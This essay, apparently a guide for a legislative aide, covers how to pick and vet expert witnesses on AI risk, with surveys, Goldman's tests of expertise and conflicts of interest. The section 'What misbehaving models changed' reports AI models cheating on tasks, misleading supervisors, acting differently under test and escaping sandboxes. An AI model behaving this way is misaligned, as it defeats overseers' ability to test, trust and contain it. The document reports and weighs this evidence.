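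The groups also differ over whether to study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. Researchers in every discipline wanted more studies of how AI affects people than they were carrying out. But technical researchers valued these studies less than researchers who study AI in its social setting did, and collaborated less with other disciplines. Some interviewees had good reasons for caution, including badly designed experiments and models that change before a study is finished. Others described prejudice, including one theoretical researcher who avoided studying people for fear that colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research".

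Cost matters too. One interviewee abandoned a planned $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another said computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and the interviewees volunteered, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already like this kind of research, and the real reluctance could be greater. A committee that wants to know what AI does to people should ask a technical witness whether anyone has studied actual users, because the witness may be relying on simulations of them.

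### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most bitter dispute between the groups is about attention. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction takes money, talent and political time away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them from marginalised groups. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar complaint. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, the editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Kamala Harris, then US vice president, put the point to that year's AI safety summit in Britain by asking whether, when a woman's abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, that is not existential for her.

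Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the charge into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, and the investment and hype this attracts distract from present harms. They answered that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. They accepted that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could cause a distraction. So the charge might apply to some companies' lobbying but not to researchers who sincerely fear extinction.

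In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested how warnings of extinction from AI affect the public, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Every group remained more concerned about present harms.

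One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a few headlines don't make readers stop caring about discrimination or misinformation.

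*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but when a hearing has a fixed number of witnesses, one risk does displace another in a limited sense. If a virologist and a safety researcher take the last places, the sociologist who studies hiring software does not testify.

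Governments can address present harms and catastrophic risks in the same policy. Wang notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights and workers as well as biological risks, while a California bill concentrated on mass casualties and huge financial losses. These examples show that a policy can cover both or concentrate on catastrophe, but not how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The aide can at least avoid the problem by holding separate hearings.

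### What misbehaving models changed

For years, the case for alignment risk rested mainly on arguments about what a capable system would do, supported by small examples of software finding loopholes in its instructions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly had evidence from working models, which cheated on tasks, misled the people supervising them and behaved differently when a situation looked like a test. AI agents also escaped the sandboxes, or restricted environments, meant to contain them.

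Sceptics can therefore no longer say that such behaviour exists only in thought experiments. A committee can ask a witness for the transcript, the instructions the model received and the number of attempts in which nothing went wrong. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* lists "existence proofs" and "stress tests" among the forms these experiments take. An existence proof shows that a model can do something under some conditions, perhaps very unusual ones, but not how often it would do it in an office.

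Ethics researchers are useful in assessing alignment risk because they have spent years arguing about whether tests measure what their designers think they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at safety and ethics papers that took the other field seriously or included its concerns, and found that about three-quarters from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. Safety researchers had noticed, for example, that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting words such as "not".

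If a company trains its model to stop cheating and the recorded cheating falls, the model may be cheating less or may have learned to avoid detection. Bengio fears that companies are rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught. A lower score on a test of misbehaviour is therefore weak reassurance unless researchers can also find what the test missed.

The prizewinners also disagree about the escapes. Bengio thinks recent incidents show that AI can plan over days or weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blames insecure sandboxes. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also blames weak security rather than a drive towards autonomy. These explanations are compatible, because a hole in the sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it looked for a way out or what it did next.

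Other specialists could settle more of this than the prizewinners can from a distance. A security practitioner could examine the sandbox and judge whether a competent team would have left the hole. A safety researcher with access to the model could rerun it from the same starting point with different instructions and see whether it still tried to leave. If it stopped trying when the instructions no longer rewarded finishing by any means, the company could probably fix the fault. If it kept trying, LeCun's explanation would no longer be enough.

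## Testing whether a candidate knows the subject

The aide cannot rerun the model or inspect the sandbox, and so has to decide whether to believe Bengio's or LeCun's account of the escaped agents. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can ever make such a choice rationally. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman was a little more hopeful, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rivals: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and other appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

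### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice usually can't judge a technical argument on its merits. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and most of the argument's premises will be esoteric. Even a novice who accepts the premises may not see how strongly they support the conclusion.

The novice can still learn something by watching the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and fluency, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

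This kind of evidence has two weaknesses for AI risk. Witnesses who answer only the committee's questions never have to answer each other, so the aide might send each candidate's written argument to a rival beforehand and ask for a reply. Judging whether a reply works can also take expertise. For example, a committee could easily mistake LeCun's point about insecure sandboxes for a complete answer to Bengio.

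Goldman describes credentials as a record of past agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when they judge that the student has mastered what they consider fundamental, so the doctorate is only as reliable as their own expertise. With AI risk, the usual problem is that a credential certifies knowledge of a related subject. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning understands how models learn but may never have studied how a model could deceive its supervisors. A fellowship in AI safety shows that people already in that field thought well of the applicant.

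A candidate's interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to find out about, but they only give a reason why the candidate might be wrong. They help less when both rivals have them, or when a whole field shares a bias that outsiders can't see.

### When agreement counts for little

Counting the experts on each side of a dispute can mislead, because some may only be repeating others. Goldman gives the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion, even though each is right exactly as often as the guru.

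Suppose a committee thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a certain researcher would assert it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Hearing the researcher assert it doubles the odds that it is true, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If a second, equally reliable researcher reached the same view independently, the odds double again and the probability rises to 80%. But if the second researcher is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 67%, however many others repeat the claim too.

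The second researcher doesn't have to be a slavish follower for this to happen. Goldman shows that agreement adds nothing if the second expert is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. In symbols, where H is the claim and X and Y stand for the two experts believing it, Y adds evidence for H only if

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not H).

If the second researcher agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 75% when the first is wrong, agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by only 1.2, raising the probability from 67% to 71%.

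Experts who share teachers, funders or sources are likely to share mistakes, so the two sides of that inequality will be close together. Goldman thinks this is very common, because a third person has often influenced two experts who haven't influenced each other. Ahmed and colleagues described a community of this kind around AI safety. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, which introduces McLean's 17 interviews, objected that most of the interviewees worked for leading AI companies, for the funder Open Philanthropy, or for its close allies and grantees. The reader thought this made the group more optimistic than safety researchers at other organisations, but conceded that ties to a funder vary in strength, since one researcher may get 5% of a budget from it while another gets nearly all of it and works in the same office.

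This also applies to sceptics of AI risk. Ten sceptics who all learned from the same professor would count for less than ten who formed their views independently.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reached it in different ways. According to Goldman, this can happen when the second expert has done a separate experiment, or has tested the first expert's reasons against objections the first had not considered. If a security practitioner who had inspected the sandbox and a safety researcher who had rerun the model both concluded that the agent was trying to leave, the committee should take that more seriously than a letter signed by fifty people who had read the same report. A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. In Goldman's example, scientific creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

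### Does a vocabulary test measure knowledge?

An easier test is to ask whether a candidate knows the basic ideas of the field. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested AI experts this way. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

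Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. Field found that 63% did not know "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, because those help with almost any goal. Another term, "scalable oversight", was unknown to 58%. It means methods, such as debate, for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Both figures include people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

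People who knew the terms were also more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

There is a rival explanation, which is that the terms measure membership. People who already fear AI join reading groups and learn what the group calls things, while a sceptic has little reason to. If so, the worry comes first and the vocabulary follows. A survey taken at one moment can't easily tell these apart, but some of Field's other results help:

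- Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most did not know the term for the argument. Some people evidently hold the idea without the word.
- Even in machine learning, 43% of respondents did not know "empirical risk minimisation", the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training examples. Many of them probably use it every week, so not recognising a term is weak evidence of ignorance.
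- The relationship between vocabulary and worry was loose. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which means that it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents' views barely changed, whichever passage they read. This counts somewhat against Field's explanation, because if sceptics simply hadn't seen the argument, reading it should have changed some minds. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the questions after it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

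Both explanations are probably partly right, but Goldman's paper suggests why the test is limited either way. Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers to a field's main questions from knowing what the evidence is and what prominent researchers think of it. Vocabulary is at best a sign of the second kind of knowledge, and someone can have a lot of that knowledge and still be wrong about the main questions.

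The aide would learn more by asking a sceptic to explain, in ordinary words, why someone might expect an AI system to resist being switched off, and then what is wrong with that argument. A sceptic who can do both has considered the argument. The aide could also ask worried candidates to explain how engineers train a current model and which step might produce the behaviour they fear, since Field found the safety researchers slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms than the others.

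### Asking experts only about their own areas

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to stop experts from guessing about subjects they didn't know. They surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

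MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited its panel in four ways. The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form on which anyone could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 took part. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk, which could be policy documents or widely read preprints. The panel therefore had no academic entry requirement, and it included risk managers from financial companies as well as professors, government officials and staff of national AI safety institutes.

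Participants rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. A reporter who quotes this should add that "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

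Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Having them answer only about their own areas could make this worse, because people may be especially worried about whatever they have chosen to study. The rule that keeps out uninformed guesses also keeps out some informed people who looked at a risk, thought it minor and went to work on something else. That seems acceptable when the question is how a given harm would happen, but less so when it is which of 24 risks deserves the most money.

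One result suggests that the restriction made a difference. Participants could also name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, including risks they had not claimed to know about. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure, but twentieth when self-declared specialists rated severity. The two questions aren't equivalent, so this is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to ask whether a poll of "AI experts" let everyone answer every question.

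Nobody tested whether the participants knew the areas they claimed. By the last round they had all seen one another's answers, so the final ratings are probably better considered than the first ones, but they are not 272 independent opinions in Goldman's sense.

### Forecasting records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without understanding how they do it. Experts whom the novice has identified this way can then vouch for others.

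Some claims about AI can be checked soon enough to test whether a candidate knows the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that models scored much higher than forecasters expected on three tests, including one of mathematics, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

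Accurate forecasting in one area may not extend even to a neighbouring one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 result on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking that would matter much more to a committee studying cyber risk, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

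Few individuals leave a record that others can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, is an exception. In 2021 he published an essay describing the world year by year up to 2026, and he reviews it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. But an author who grades their own narrative can choose which sentences count as predictions. Dated questions with stated probabilities are harder to reinterpret.

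### Why predicting capabilities differs from predicting harm

A forecaster who foresaw every benchmark score might still be a poor guide to how many people AI will hurt, because harm depends on more than a model's capability. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that a model would outscore virologists by 2025 could reasonably also have predicted that novices with such a model would do much better in a laboratory, but the trial by Hong and colleagues did not find that.

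In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did, but came closest to predicting the result of that laboratory trial. One possible reason is that they usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This habit misleads them when test scores are rising fast, but helps them predict whether beginners will finish a difficult task. It would mislead them again if harm started to rise as fast as the scores have.

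Forecasters of severe harms also get almost no feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, a difference that matters enormously for policy. The first expert's estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies 99%, so ten such years would favour the second by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. Warnings can also make a forecaster's record misleading, because a hospital that repairs its network after hearing a forecast may prevent the attack and make the forecaster look alarmist.

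So a record of predicting capabilities is useful mainly for questions about capabilities. On harm, the aide could look for predictions about smaller events that do happen, such as how many ransomware attacks there will be next year or how long hospitals will take to repair a flaw.

### How far safety researchers agree

Some judgements are never proved right or wrong. If a committee asks a safety researcher which of two research projects the government should fund, for example, it will rarely find out whether the answer was right. The best available check is whether other researchers would have given the same answer.

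In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether safety researchers agree on which research proposals are better. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then took the proposals two at a time and checked whether researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same one.

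At first they agreed 53% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, but that figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 65 comparisons. For every other combination of confidence and stage, agreement was between 42% and 59%, which is not clearly better than chance. The 59% came from researchers who felt strongly confident before any discussion, so their confidence may have meant only a little.

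Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A more usual method gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. They selected these pairs because they expected agreement, so 77% is closer to a best case than to what a committee should expect on an ordinary question. An aide who asked a chatbot instead would do worse, since the best model they tested matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

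Recordings of the discussions show what the researchers disagreed about. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. But in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix misreadings and gaps in knowledge like these fairly quickly.

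The study probably makes the field look more divided than it is. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the published schedule supports this. Some were judging work outside their specialty. One model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been about equally good, leaving little to agree on. Even so, a committee that gets a quick, confident answer from one safety researcher about what to fund has mostly learned that researcher's opinion.

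### Six questions for a candidate

The aide needs no technical training to ask these, though a colleague with some could help with the answers.

1. Which parts of this claim have you worked on yourself? Saeri and colleagues had to take their experts' word for it, but an aide can ask to see the experiment, the incident report or the code. A good candidate will also name the parts that someone else should answer.
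2. Who disagrees with you, and what is their best argument? The aide can then ask that person whether the candidate put it fairly, and whether the candidate's reply deals with it.
3. Can you explain the main idea without using the field's own terms? This gives a fair chance to people who know the idea under another name, whom Field's survey would have counted as unfamiliar with it. It is harder for someone who has learned only the words.
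4. Who reached the same conclusion by a different route? If everyone the candidate names has the same teacher, funder or source, the committee should treat them as something close to one opinion.
5. What have you predicted in writing, with a date and a probability, and what happened? It helps to ask separately about what AI would be able to do and about what harm would follow. Someone with no misses has probably made few predictions, or vague ones.
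6. When did a colleague last change your mind about this, and how? In the study by Baig and colleagues, strongly confident researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only after they had talked a proposal through with someone else. A candidate who can't think of an occasion may not have had that conversation yet.

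## Money, employment and access: judging independence

A candidate who answers all six questions well may still have a reason to slant the answers. Most people who have seen the strongest models work for the companies that make them, take money from those companies, or use the models with the companies' permission, so the aide often has to choose between knowledge and independence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this unusual among global scientific problems, because the industry that governments might regulate also controls the data and is a major funder of the research.

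### Four ties and which way they pull

Salary and shares are the most obvious ties between an expert and an AI company. Employees who criticise their company risk their jobs, and their shares may fall if a regulator delays a product, so they have a reason to call the company's models safe. But their shares rise when investors think the models are powerful. An employee might therefore understate the danger of one product while overstating what AI in general can do.

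A company that gives research grants can influence a professor's work by choosing which questions to pay for, without dictating the conclusions. A professor who wants the grant renewed may also avoid subjects that would embarrass the company. As a result, some research probably never gets done, and nobody can detect the gap by reading the published papers.

Philanthropic funding probably biases AI safety researchers towards alarm, since some of their largest funders give because they fear a catastrophe. An organisation founded to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to raise money after announcing that the danger was small. Philanthropists also pay for fellowships that place staff in Congress, so an aide may have the same financial tie as an expert who testifies there.

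Access to models can affect independence even without payment. Outsiders who test a model before release, or receive it through a programme such as Project Glasswing, depend on the company to invite them again, which could soften their criticism. They could also overrate the model, because having used it is more prestigious if the model is important.

An expert may have held the opinion before forming any of these ties. People who fear AI apply for jobs in AI safety, and funders look for people who share their worries, so it is worth asking a candidate whether the opinion or the tie came first.

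### Do companies warn of danger to sell their products?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who predict extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

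Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a more careful version of the claim. A warning can be sincere and still advertise the technology, because customers may assume that something able to end civilisation can also do everyday office tasks. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, which makes it hard to refute but also means it is no evidence that the warnings are false.

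The more serious accusation is that executives don't believe what they say. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Neither man had an AI model to sell at the time. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent outcome. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, but readers can check the dates for themselves.

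The idea that fear sells AI also fits badly with statements by other executives whose companies had AI to sell. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called worries about an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that they were overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, saying in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

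The timing of the 2026 warnings is more suspicious. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that both companies needed fresh capital and could present themselves as cautious market leaders. But their AI agents had also recently hacked into outside systems, which would give an honest executive reason to sound more worried. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, which would be an expensive way to get publicity if the pause lasts.

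The charge that companies want to shape regulation has better support. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. An executive can be right about the danger and still propose a law that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the committee should check the warning with safety researchers who own no shares, and the proposed law with lawyers and competitors.

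### The same test for the critics

If Amodei's shares are a reason to discount his warnings, LeCun's reassurances deserve the same treatment, because his company's products would look more attractive if today's models were a dead end. The same reasoning applies to the security firms that played down Mythos Preview.

Researchers with university affiliations may also have commercial interests that their papers don't disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a paper by Bommasani and colleagues that called for AI policy based on evidence. Five of that paper's seventeen authors had undisclosed business ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. *Pitfalls* argues that demands for more evidence can delay regulation, which benefits the industry facing it. The ties don't make the call for evidence unreasonable, but the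 paper should have disclosed them.

The same interest can also be used to explain opposite views. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, wrote that Bengio and Hinton had a vested interest in AI's success because they had spent their careers developing it. Bengio had by then signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Hinton left Google the same year to warn about the technology. Dandurand and colleagues treated the letter as more AI hype. If enthusiasm and alarm both count as signs of the same interest, knowing about it doesn't help an aide predict which way a witness will lean.

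Advocates deserve the same scrutiny. Kokotajlo founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and it would have less reason to exist if the danger turned out to be small. But he began warning about AI when he had a financial interest in playing down the danger, so the non-profit can't be why he started.

When judging independence, it helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's interests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with that warning, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. An employee gains little from admitting that. An advocate who says that one of the feared risks is minor deserves extra credit for the same reason.

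### Does money change findings?

Studies show that company money is widespread in AI research, but offer little evidence on whether it changes conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and argued that an AI ethics conference sponsored by technology companies should seem as odd as a health conference paid for by cigarette makers. The comparison gives reason for concern but does not measure bias. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that such papers attract more citations, are more insular and favour recent work. Companies may simply fund researchers whose work others would have cited anyway.

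The stronger evidence comes from medicine and nutrition, where researchers can compare many studies of similar products. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a Cochrane Collaboration systematic review of 48 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and less likely to find harms.

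*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. That is a gap of 12 percentage points, and the odds ratio of 2.9 doesn't mean favourable results were about three times as likely. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison can't show how trials without it would have turned out.

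In nutrition, Lesser and colleagues looked at 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Katan (2007) explains in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* that the odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study than when industry had not. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the other 19.

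Not every comparison finds that funding affects conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula additives, found no significant link between funder and conclusion. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that had other funders (64%). With only 11 trials in the second group, the review could easily have missed a real difference.

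Sponsors may get better results partly because they pay to test products that already look promising, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The lesson also applies imperfectly to AI. A drug company almost always wants its trial to show that the drug is safe and effective. If a test shows that an AI company's model can hack a network, the company may benefit if the result impresses customers, or suffer if it alarms regulators. The aide can expect interests to matter for AI research too, but can't assume that they always make the danger look smaller.

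### What former employees know, and what binds them

Former employees have seen how a company works from the inside and no longer draw its salary. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could tell a committee from recent experience that models can detect when someone is testing them. Although he had resigned in protest, he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

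Former employees' knowledge of a company goes out of date. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and has not worked on its current models. People who resign over safety are also not a fair sample of the staff, because colleagues who disagreed with them had less reason to leave.

Some former employees may not be free to talk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also released them from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Quartz. Because of that exception, a former employee who doesn't criticise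 OpenAI may still be bound by a contract.

Current employees risk more. In October 2026 OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while the three denied sharing anything confidential. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but other employees will probably be more careful about whom they talk to.

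The law gives them limited help. Sayidali and colleagues explain that American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. California's SB 53 protects some warnings about danger, but only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Before inviting a former employee, the aide should ask which agreements still apply, and could ask the company for a written release.

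### Disclosure and its gaps

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, because the committee still hears the witness but knows about the tie. The US House of Representatives has required it since 1997 under its "Truth in Testimony" rule. Witnesses from outside government must provide a CV and list any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

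The House disclosure rule covers little of what matters for AI. Its fiduciary question would apply to Amodei, but not necessarily to an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. The rule doesn't require witnesses to disclose company grants, philanthropic funding or access to unreleased models. On his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form for a House hearing, Ramzanali (2025) gave his title as Director of AI and Technology Policy, wrote that he represented "self", and answered "N/A" on government money. Nothing suggests that he broke the rule, which didn't require him to name his employer's private donors.

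Witnesses often testify as individuals rather than for their organisations. The New Republic found that 70 witnesses in the first eight months of 2021 were affiliated with think tanks known to have received foreign funding. Only 14 testified on behalf of their organisations, and 29 disclosed any relevant funding. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, an earlier investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, cites a House Rules Committee spokesman as saying that the duty to disclose depends on the invitation, so someone invited as an individual need not disclose their employer's funding. The aide who drafts the invitation can close this gap by inviting the witness as a representative of the organisation.

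The Senate had no such rule in 2021. The House kept its own for 2025–26, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) lists no change to witness disclosure. The House Armed Services Committee offers a better model, since it has also asked witnesses since 2018 about payments from any organisation, public or private, with a material interest in the subject. An aide could copy that question and add two more, about shares and access to models.

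Even when experts disclose all their interests, a committee must still decide how much to discount what they say. Recusal goes further by keeping experts out of discussions in which they have a stake. It works better on a standing panel that considers many questions than at a hearing, where members can ask any witness about anything. Even at a hearing, the chair could ask a laboratory employee what a model did in a test, and ask someone else whether the law should restrict the model.

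Balancing a panel means choosing people whose interests conflict. If Amodei and LeCun agreed on something, their rivalry would make the agreement more convincing. But they might agree because both run AI companies, so the panel still needs people from outside the industry.

### How exclusion changes a list of five

Exclusion is simple to explain, and the European Union requires members of its scientific panel on AI to be independent of AI providers. Suppose the aide is planning a separate hearing on alignment risk and has a list of five people:

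| Candidate | Publicly known tie | Worried about extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in 2026, had OpenAI shares | Yes |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024, founded a non-profit that warns about AI | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | His research organisation takes money from funders worried about existential risk | Yes |

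Barring anyone who runs or works for an AI company would remove Amodei, the committee's only current source inside a frontier laboratory, and LeCun, its only sceptic. The three who remain all fear extinction, so the public might mistake the unanimity created by the rule for a consensus among experts.

If the aide also bars former employees and shareholders of frontier laboratories, the rule would exclude Coxon and Kokotajlo and leave only Bengio. It would treat Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, much like someone who had kept them. Barring people whose organisations take money from funders worried about AI risk would exclude Bengio as well.

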